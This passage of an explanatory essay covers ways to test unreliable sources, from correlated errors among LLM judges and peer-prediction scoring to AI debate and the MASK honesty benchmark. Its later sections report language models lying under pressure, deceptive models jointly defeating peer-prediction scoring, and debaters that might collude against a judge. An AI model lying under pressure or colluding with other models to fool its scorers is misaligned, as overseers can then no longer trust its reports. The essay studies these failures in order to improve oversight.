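Ten sources count as ten independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even a thousand models would count as fewer than 2.6.

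When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and on about 29 of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so the models may have given a defensible minority reading on some of these questions.

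More recent models are more accurate but not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three models count as about 1.4 independent judges.

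If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, equally often in both directions, one judge's approval has a likelihood ratio of 11.5. Approval from both would have a ratio of about 132 if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.56, the ratio is only about 19, so the second approval still adds evidence, but much less than an independent one would.

Adding more models soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel of 32 models on tasks like Kohli's counted as only about two. Replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker ones improved the panel, because the strong models duplicated one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but a user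 who didn't know the answer could not tell which one.

A panel can become more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five less accurate models and three Google models to their panel of three, its effective number rose from 1.4 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote on the main test fell from 93.3% to 91.5%.

Agreement between models can also work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested several ways to choose among twelve answers that one strong model had given to each question. On every set of questions that wasn't already too easy, the consensus of several models beat every other method except having the correct answers. The paper attributes this success to differences between the models' errors. The number of possible answers may also matter. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when there are many ways to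 be wrong, mistakes can scatter while correct answers coincide. But the same paper found that a model often keeps returning to one wrong answer, in which case asking it again adds little evidence.

A user can reduce the problem by combining different kinds of source, such as a model and a reference book, just as people run a Lean proof through checkers written by separate teams. If she has some questions with known answers, she can also measure how often her sources are wrong on the same questions before relying on their agreement.

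### How large a penalty has to be

Spot checks can make a source more reliable even if most of its claims go unchecked. A salesman drives his own car to visit clients and claims £10 in expenses for each trip. His employer cannot check every trip, but she phones a few clients at random to ask whether he came.

Suppose he considers claiming for a trip he never made. Let g be what he gains if nobody checks, F what he loses if he is caught, and p the chance of a check. On average, the lie earns him (1 − p)g − pF, while honesty earns him nothing extra. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as lying if:

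pF ≥ (1 − p)g

If g is £10 and p is 5%, F must be at least 0.95 × 10 / 0.05, or £190. If p is 1%, the penalty must be at least £990. Refusing to pay for the false claim is not enough unless every claim is checked, because refusal alone makes F zero and he has nothing to lose by trying.

The employer may not be able to impose such a penalty. If she can take at most £100 from him, she has to check at least one trip in eleven. Dismissal may be a far larger penalty than £190 for a man who wants to keep his job, but a very small one for a man who is leaving next week.

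Checks can also go wrong. Suppose a phone call exposes only 90% of invented trips, and 10% of clients forget a real visit and say the salesman never came. The penalty then has to rise to about £239, and an honest salesman loses about £1.20 per claim on average. A higher penalty would cost him more. An employer who relies on rare checks and huge penalties therefore needs very accurate checks, or honest people will have good reason to work elsewhere.

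Deterrence depends on how likely the salesman thinks a check is when he makes his claim. If he knows that nobody can check a particular trip, p is zero and no penalty will deter him. But if a client dies after the salesman has put in his claim, the claim may still deserve belief, because he made it expecting that the employer might phone the client.

The employer has to keep checking, too. If the policy works, she will find no false claims and may decide that the phone calls are a waste of time. Once the salesman notices that she has stopped, he again has an incentive to lie.

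### When silence is bad news

The employer could instead ask the salesman to show a parking receipt from each visit. If he normally gets one, she can treat a missing receipt as evidence that he didn't make the visit. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why people with evidence often reveal it even when they would prefer to hide it.

Suppose a woman is selling a used car and has an inspector's report that rates it from 1 to 10. She can show the report or keep it to herself, but she cannot alter it. Buyers consider all ten ratings equally likely and will pay £1,000 for each point they expect the car to have. If no seller showed a report, every car would sell for £5,500, so sellers with a rating of 6 or more would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then realise that a seller who shows no report has a rating between 1 and 5, worth £3,000 on average, so sellers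 with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing the report. Buyers can then infer that any car offered without a report is rated 1.

This depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a report. If half of all sellers never had an inspection, a silent seller may have no report to hide. Sellers with ratings from 1 to 4 can then also stay silent, and buyers will pay about £4,640 for an unrated car. It also depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information were too trusting and guessed too high.

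The argument applies to an AI developer that announces a success without saying how many attempts it took. The developer probably knows the number and could publish it. Unless it has another reason to withhold the number, readers should suspect that the number is high.

### What cheap talk can convey

Often a source can make claims but offer no evidence for them. Economists call such claims cheap talk if the source gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much information a self-interested source can still convey this way.

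Suppose a school caretaker knows how much this year's repairs will cost, and the head teacher knows only that any amount from £0 to £1,000 is equally likely. She wants to give him exactly what he needs, but he always wants £100 more. If she believed whatever figure he named, he would add £100 to the true cost. If she expected that and subtracted £100, he would add £200. She therefore cannot trust an exact figure from him.

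But he can tell her truthfully whether the repairs are small or large. Suppose "small" means below £300 and "large" means above it. The head gives £150 if he says "small" and £650 if he says "large", the middle of each range. If the true cost is exactly £300, he would like £400, which is equally far from £150 and £650, so he doesn't mind which he says. If the cost is lower, he prefers £150, and if it is higher, he prefers £650, so he has no reason to lie about the range.

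In this example, he can convey at most two ranges. If he wanted only £10 more than he needed, he could credibly distinguish up to seven. If he wanted at least £250 more, he could convey nothing, because he would say "large" whatever the repairs cost.

Crawford and Sobel assume that the source does not mind lying. A caretaker who does mind can tell the head the exact cost, and if she knows he is honest, she can believe him. Experiments suggest that many people fall between these two cases. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) found that people playing a game of this kind revealed more than the theory predicted. Receipts would help even if the caretaker were dishonest, because the head could assume the worst about any repair without one.

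### Prelec's truth serum

Some answers can't be checked against records or by asking someone else. Suppose a factory manager wants to know how many workers read the safety manual before signing a form saying they had. Drazen Prelec's "A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data" (2004) proposes a way to reward truthful answers to such questions without knowing which answers are true.

Each worker says whether he read the manual or skipped it, and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. He then receives two scores. The first depends on whether his own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

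score for an answer = log (actual share / average predicted share)

The logarithm is positive if the answer is surprisingly common and negative if it is surprisingly rare. Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions, which gives low predictions more weight than an ordinary average does. The second score is zero if the worker's prediction matches the actual shares exactly, and becomes more negative the further off he is. He can expect the best score by predicting what he really believes.

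To see why the first score favours the truth, suppose all the workers know that at factories like theirs, either 60% or 20% of people skip the manual, and at first they think both equally likely. Each worker treats his own behaviour as evidence. By the odds rule, someone who skipped it puts the chance that 60% did so at three in four, and therefore expects 50% of the others to have skipped it. Someone who read it puts that chance at one in three, and expects 33%. If everyone answers truthfully, the scores are:

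| | If 60% skipped it | If 20% skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "skipped" | 43% | 36% |
| Score for saying "skipped" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for saying "read" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

A worker who skipped the manual thinks the first column is three times as likely as the second. He can expect about +0.11 if he admits skipping it and −0.19 if he lies. A worker who read the manual can expect about +0.05 if he says so and −0.28 if he denies it. Both do better by telling the truth, even though nobody else knows whether they read it.

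The method works because people who skipped the manual expect skipping to be more common than people who read it do. The readers' lower guesses pull down the average prediction, so a worker who skipped the manual expects his own answer to be more common than that average.

Prelec's proof needs several assumptions. The workers must start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is, and those who give the same true answer must draw the same conclusions from it. Each worker must care about his score and expect the others to be truthful. There must also be enough workers that one person's answer hardly affects the shares, though Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version of the method for small groups.

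A worker may also care about things other than the reward, such as avoiding embarrassment. In the example, a worker who skipped the manual gains about 0.3 points on average by admitting it. If he would pay £5 to avoid the embarrassment, the factory has to pay more than £16 per point to get him to admit it.

The workers can also coordinate. If they all agree to say "read" and to predict that everybody will say "read", they each score zero. When the two scores have equal weight, a truthful group also earns zero in total, because its gains on the first score equal its losses on the second, so the group has no financial reason to prefer the truth to an agreed lie. The factory could give the prediction score half weight, but truthful workers would then earn an average of only about 0.04 points each, which is unlikely to outweigh much embarrassment. The workers could also agree to swap the two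 answers and earn exactly what they would by telling the truth.

The truth serum also rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not it is true. Prelec later adapted it with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy to find correct answers. Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get this wrong. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and 60% say yes, but the group's average prediction was that 75% would. "No" is then surprisingly popular, because 40% chose it when the group predicted 25%, and it is correct. This works only if the people who are right know more about the others' mistakes than the others know about them. MIT's page on the research, *bayesian truth serum*, lists projects on chess, medical diagnosis, artistic judgments and political forecasts.

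### Peer prediction for language models

The truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward a source according to how its reports relate to other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely it is that one of them, the target, would give its answer. The expert then reads a second model's answer and makes the estimate again. The second model, the source, scores:

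log (probability after reading the source's answer) − log (probability before)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 30%, the source scores log 3, or about 1.1. The models take turns in each role, and the expert never sees the correct answer. The idea is that an honest and well-informed answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes. If all the models start from the same beliefs, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to score higher by deceiving while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives them a higher expected score.

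To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers.

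A weak expert was often an advantage. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the models they assessed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and so relies heavily on the source's answer, which means a misleading answer harms its prediction more. In one comparison, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters rose as the answers became more correct, while those from an expert with 7 billion fell slightly. Choosing the strongest available expert could therefore make the method worse.

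The models could also defeat the scoring method as a group. In one test with four models, deception scored lower than honesty when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A smaller expert did better in a similar test, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models were instructed separately and had no plan to cooperate. The theorem does not cover models that coordinate their lies.

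How well the scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. Across topics in mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities, and for general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that more accurate answers tended to score lower. The method did best in a field where people can often check the answers anyway.

Shared mistakes may explain some of this. If several models have learned the same false date for a battle, a model that repeats it helps the expert predict the others, while one that gives the correct date may not. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few peer prediction methods give good incentives without assumptions about how the participants' information is related. Those assumptions are hard to test when nobody knows the right answers.

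If somebody can find a few right answers, spot checks may be the better choice. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) considered students who grade one another's work while teaching assistants mark a few of the same assignments. In the simplest scheme, students whose grading is checked earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant, and the rest get the reward automatically. Gao and colleagues showed that this gives students a stronger incentive to grade honestly, with fewer checks, than a large class of peer prediction methods. Spot checks can catch students who all agree to give every essay a B, because an assistant who has read the essays will give different grades.

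## Testing a source by questioning it

Someone who knows less than a source can still ask it questions and see whether the answers withstand scrutiny, even though she cannot grade its claims the way a teaching assistant grades an essay.

In the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, two elders swear that they saw a woman called Susanna with a lover in a garden, and the assembly condemns her to death. Daniel was not in the garden and has no other witness. He separates the elders and asks each which tree the lovers were under. One says a mastic tree and the other says an oak, so the assembly frees her.

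Suppose the garden has ten kinds of tree. Two liars who each pick one at random will give the same answer one time in ten, while two honest witnesses might do so eight times in ten. Matching answers would therefore have multiplied the odds that the elders' story was true by 8, and matching answers to three independent questions like this one would have multiplied them by 512. The mismatch divides the odds by only 4.5, because honest people can also misremember a tree. These figures assume that the elders did not expect the question. If they had agreed on an oak beforehand, their answers would have matched whether or not they were lying.

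### Cross-examination

Courts question witnesses for similar reasons. Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) lists four weaknesses of human testimony that lawyers call the hearsay dangers: misperception, memory loss, ambiguity and insincerity. Misperception and memory loss are failures of competence, and insincerity is a failure of honesty. Ambiguity can mislead a hearer even when the speaker is both honest and competent.

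Suppose a woman says she saw her neighbour's van leave at nine. If she testifies in court, the neighbour's lawyer can ask how far away she was, when she first told anyone, whether she meant nine in the morning, and whether she and the neighbour have quarrelled. If a police officer repeats her statement instead, he cannot answer most of these questions. American courts therefore generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, although the rule has many exceptions.

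John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth. His claim is hard to test, because courts seldom learn the truth in some other way. Jurors learn little from watching a witness's face, as the experiments on lie detection showed. Cross-examination is more useful when it brings out facts that jurors can assess.

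*How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, describes such a case. 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness in a lawsuit over a deadly explosion in Houston. When lawyers questioned him before the trial, he admitted to using ChatGPT extensively for his report and handed over about 350 pages of chat history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." The jury later assigned 3M 30% of the fault. The chat history may not have been the reason, but it gave the jurors important information about how he had reached his opinion.

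### Machines as witnesses

In 2003, officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which put a labelled marker north of the border. He objected that the marker was hearsay. The appeals court agreed that the marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed it, but held that the output of a mechanical process is not hearsay.

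Roth thinks such output still depends on the credibility of a source. A machine is not dishonest and does not forget, but its programming may cause it to give false results by design. It may also give ambiguous output or analyse an event wrongly. She calls these the black box dangers. They can come from the people who built or operated the machine. For example, a mistyped coordinate could have moved Lizarraga-Tirado's marker across the border.

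She wants courts to keep admitting some risky machine evidence, since they adopted machines largely because human witnesses are unreliable. But she would let the other side test the machine before trial by giving it different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. For example, a driver's lawyer could run a breath tester on samples with a known alcohol content. Unlike the manufacturer's own tests, this lets the lawyer choose the cases most likely to make the machine fail.

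A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted it, says the hearsay rule probably does not apply to such output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The draft instead uses the test for expert witnesses. The evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case.

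The revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain this, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the committee's note allows an expert to make up for the missing explanation by describing how developers trained the system and citing studies that show a low error rate. This is close to Durán's view that good evidence of reliability can justify belief in an opaque system's output.

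The rule is not in force. On 7 May, the committee decided to study the revised draft further before publishing it for comment, which put any such rule more than three years away (Bloomberg Law, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). The Justice Department opposed the earlier draft, arguing that existing rules already apply (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). At a hearing in October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). On 3 November, Overley reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project (*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

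Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, favors extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No current rule squarely prevents this testimony. Under Bellin's proposal, a court would need a reason to admit ChatGPT's statement, as it would if the officer were repeating what a stranger told him. That seems a sensible default, but many existing hearsay exceptions rest on ideas about when people tell the truth and may not suit a machine.

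A lawyer can ask a chatbot as many questions as he likes, but he can't cross-examine it as he would a witness. The threat of a perjury charge doesn't deter it, and its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe how it produced that answer. The lawyer needs questions that are useful even if he believes nothing the chatbot says about itself.

### Telling two graphs apart

Computer scientists have designed such questions for certain mathematical claims. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or understand how it reached its answers.

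Take the claim that two graphs differ. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. For example, four points joined in a row as A–B–C–D form the same graph as C–A–D–B. A graph in which A has a line to each of the other three is different, because no point in the row has three lines. This is easy to see with four points, but no known method for telling whether two graphs differ is guaranteed to be fast for all large graphs.

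Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the verifier to test the claim without solving the problem herself:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. She asks the prover which graph she started with.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was renamed. If they are the same, the renamed graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Even if the verifier initially gave the claim only one chance in a thousand, 20 correct answers would make her about 99.9% sure.

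The test works even if the prover is dishonest, as long as the verifier keeps her coin tosses secret. A prover that could see them, or predict them because she used a bad random number generator, would answer every question correctly whether or not the graphs differed.

The test also convinces only the person who runs it. Someone who later reads a record of 20 questions and 20 correct answers cannot tell whether the verifier leaked the coin tosses to the prover. He has to trust the verifier or run the test himself.

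### How a lie leads to another lie

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A few years later, Adi Shamir proved that they work for every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long the computation took. For example, a prover could convince a verifier that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a board far too large for the verifier to analyse.

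Shamir's proof turns such questions into claims about sums, which the verifier can test. For example, let f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of f are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose the prover claims that they add up to 10.

The verifier asks for a formula that gives f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) for any x. The correct one is 1 + 7x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore has to send a false formula, such as 1 + 8x, whose values add up to 10. The verifier then picks a random number for x, such as 5, and asks the prover to justify the value its formula gives there. They do the same with y, and she picks 7.

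| | Truth | What the prover claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four values | 9 | 10 |
| Formula for x | 1 + 7x | 1 + 8x |
| Value at x = 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Formula for y, with x = 5 | 10 + 16y | 10 + 21y |
| Value at y = 7 | 122 | 157 |

The verifier can now calculate f(5, 7) herself. It is 122, so the prover lied.

With two variables, the verifier could more easily have added the four numbers herself. With 30 variables, the sum would have more than a billion terms, but she would still need only 30 rounds and one calculation of f. A false formula goes undetected only if she happens to pick a number at which it gives the true value. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks at random from a million numbers, the chance of this is at most one in a million per round, or about 0.003% over 30 rounds.

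The prover has to commit to each formula before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If it knew the numbers in advance, it could choose false formulas that gave the right values at those points. The question also has to be precise enough to turn into a sum, so the verifier could not use this method to find out whether a patient should have an operation. Shamir's theorem also assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so a real system may have established that a claim is true but lack the computing power to answer the verifier's questions.

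### Letting a second system ask the questions

In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to question AI systems about less precise matters. Two systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing for them, and a human judge decides which has won. Training both systems to win encourages each to point out mistakes in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to think of good questions herself.

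Irving and colleagues argued that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices, and one system overstates their total by £5,000. Its opponent has added them up correctly and asks for the total of each half. At least one of these must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten such steps they reach a single invoice, and the judge can read the amount for herself without adding up the other 1,023.

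Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two AI systems arguing for different digits took turns revealing them. Part of the gain may have come from reducing the choice from ten digits to two.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

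The invoice debate works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest debater knows that an argument must contain a mistake but cannot find it.

Suppose one system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes, exactly one of which is smaller than the number's square root. The system divides the possible factors up to the square root into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the opponent can determine that one of the thousand claims is false. But it may have no practical way to find out which one, and a random guess would have a one in a thousand chance of being right.

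In this case the opponent could show the judge the result of the fast test. Other questions may have no such short reply. If the judge then accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw, a dishonest system can win by making its arguments long enough, but if she rejects long arguments, she also rejects the honest ones.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

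In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with one range in a thousand containing a factor, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without saying where the mistake is. To win, the prover would have to show that some estimate is badly wrong, but if it cannot find the factor either, it cannot improve on the estimator's figure.

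The same rule can also cause trouble for an honest prover. Suppose all thousand steps of its argument are true, and a dishonest estimator gives each a 99.9% chance. Treating the steps as independent gives the whole argument only about a 37% chance of being right (0.999^1000). Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover would struggle to show that any of them is wrong.

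The proposal therefore works for honest arguments only if they are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates barely change the conclusion. An argument with three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient and 90% likely to be right, has a 99.9% chance of reaching the truth. Lowering each line to 89.9% hardly changes this. A long chain of essential steps is less stable, although Lean can check the chain if it is a mathematical proof.

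Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require stability only to make the method useful. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one. A judge who can wait does better to miss some truths than to accept falsehoods, but a doctor choosing a treatment may not be able to wait. It is also unclear how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

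### What the experiments found

The main experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, so that the adviser is right half the time.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

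Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks later that year, with weak models judging strong ones. Debate again did better than consultancy. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, which is the situation people will face when an AI system knows more than they do.

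In all of these story experiments, a judge could rely partly on direct quotations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. This is good evidence that debate can help people with real disputes, although the judges still got about three in ten claims wrong after debate.

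Beating consultancy is also a fairly low standard, because the adviser is wrong half the time by design. If a real adviser were right 90% of the time, a judge who simply believed it would do much better than 70%. Debate makes more sense when the judge has little idea how often the adviser is right, or suspects that it may mislead her on this question. *Confirmation bias* reports that in one of the 2024 experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

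*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had models debate 145 scenarios, sometimes defending the position they had chosen and sometimes the other one. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This gives sincere debaters an advantage, but a model that sincerely believes something false would have the same advantage.

The most recent results are less encouraging for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the open-source models tested. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate, though the second drop could be due to chance.

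### Trusting the judge

Another comparison in the same paper suggests why debate failed to help. It separated judges who started out mostly right from judges who started out mostly wrong:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who started mostly right | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| Judges who started mostly wrong | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

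Debate moved both the judges who were right and those who were wrong slightly further in the direction they already leaned. If the two groups were equally large, overall accuracy would have fallen from about 52% to 51%. A judge who hears a case for each side can accept the one that agrees with her and ignore the other. The consultant, arguing alone, pulled the judges who were right towards wrong answers and some of those who were wrong towards right ones.

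In cases like these, a debate still requires trust because the result depends on what the judge believed beforehand. The verifier in the graph test needs no opinion about the graphs and has to trust only her coin and her ability to rename the points correctly. The judge in the invoice debate needs to read only one number, so if she misreads 2% of invoices, she will give the wrong verdict about 2% of the time, however large the company is. But in a dispute over whether a drug is worth its side effects, the debaters may never reach a question that the judge can settle by looking. She then has to weigh their arguments, and a system trained to win will learn which bad arguments she tends to accept.

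She also has to trust that the debaters are opponents. Two systems might learn not to point out each other's mistakes, and even if they do compete, neither can point out a mistake that both have learned to treat as true. Choosing debaters from different companies may help, though their models also share many errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests using a panel of different models to address the judge's own mistakes, and reports that deliberation became beneficial when the judges were diverse. Any test of such a panel should include questions that most of its members initially get wrong.

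## Testing whether an AI system says what it believes

In debate experiments, researchers often tell a model which answer to defend, so its arguments don't reveal which answer it would have given on its own. In ordinary use, people may want to know this. A novelist who asks a model whether her book is ready for a publisher would like to know whether it would praise the book as highly to a stranger. Researchers have looked for signs of honesty in models' answers under pressure, their written reasoning, their reports about themselves and their internal states.

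### What a model could be honest about

To judge whether a model is lying, researchers need a stand-in for its belief. They can use the answer the model gives when nothing in the conversation favours a different one, or the information in its activations, which are the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. The model then counts as dishonest if its statement contradicts its ordinary answer or what its activations represent.

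Some people object that a language model has no beliefs to be sincere about. It was trained to continue text, and it can write a flat-earther's lecture as easily as an astronomer's. If neither lecture expresses a belief, a false sentence in one of them isn't a lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether models believe things as people do. It treats an answer as a model's belief if the answer is stable and the model uses it elsewhere. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France should also direct a traveller looking for the capital to Paris. In the paper's tests, larger models gave consistent answers more often.

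This reply is good enough for most purposes. If a model contains the right answer in a form it uses elsewhere but states a different one, better questions or instruments might have recovered the right answer. This is useful to know whether or not the model has a mind.

The reply does less to show that a model intends to deceive, which lying requires. Ren and colleagues write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and they treat the intention as part of the scenario rather than testing for it. They also count only false statements, so a model that misled by omission, like the radiologist who left a nodule out of her report, would pass.

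### Answers under pressure

MASK contains 1,500 examples, each about a fact that someone can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first give the model a task in which a falsehood about the fact would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a client who wants poverty to look rare. In separate conversations, they ask it neutrally about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares the positions.

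This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had confused:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | What MASK records |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate and honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate belief, but a lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate but honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate belief, and a lie that happens to be true |

The last row is Sartre's prisoner again.

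Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and most of them lied readily. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). So a developer could not expect larger models to be more honest.

The best scores are now much higher. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard, scores models by the share of examples in which they do not lie. Scores range from about 42% to 96%, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 95% when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of charts from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

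These scores slightly overstate the models' honesty because they count evasive answers, and cases where the model has no stable belief, as not lying. Scale Labs reports that such cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If a model with a score of 95.4% avoids the question 30% of the time, it lies in about 6.6% of the cases where it commits to an answer. The scores may also have risen partly because newer models no longer fall for pressure prompts written to trick models from 2024.

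Developers have also begun to train against this kind of lying. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception, as measured by MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a second model to rate how bad a response is, and training lowers the reward for bad ones. This may well produce a more honest model, or only one that has learned to give responses that the second model rates well. xAI used a modified MASK for Grok 4.20, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified", so those results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

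MASK's main weakness is that it treats a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, so it can detect inconsistent answers, as Daniel's questions did, but not a consistent falsehood. If a developer trained a model to deny a drug's side effects in every conversation, its neutral answers would match its answers under pressure, and MASK would record the denial as an honest mistake.

The automated grading is also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a model that lies half the time from one that rarely lies, but a one-point gap between two leading models may not reflect a real difference in how often they lie.

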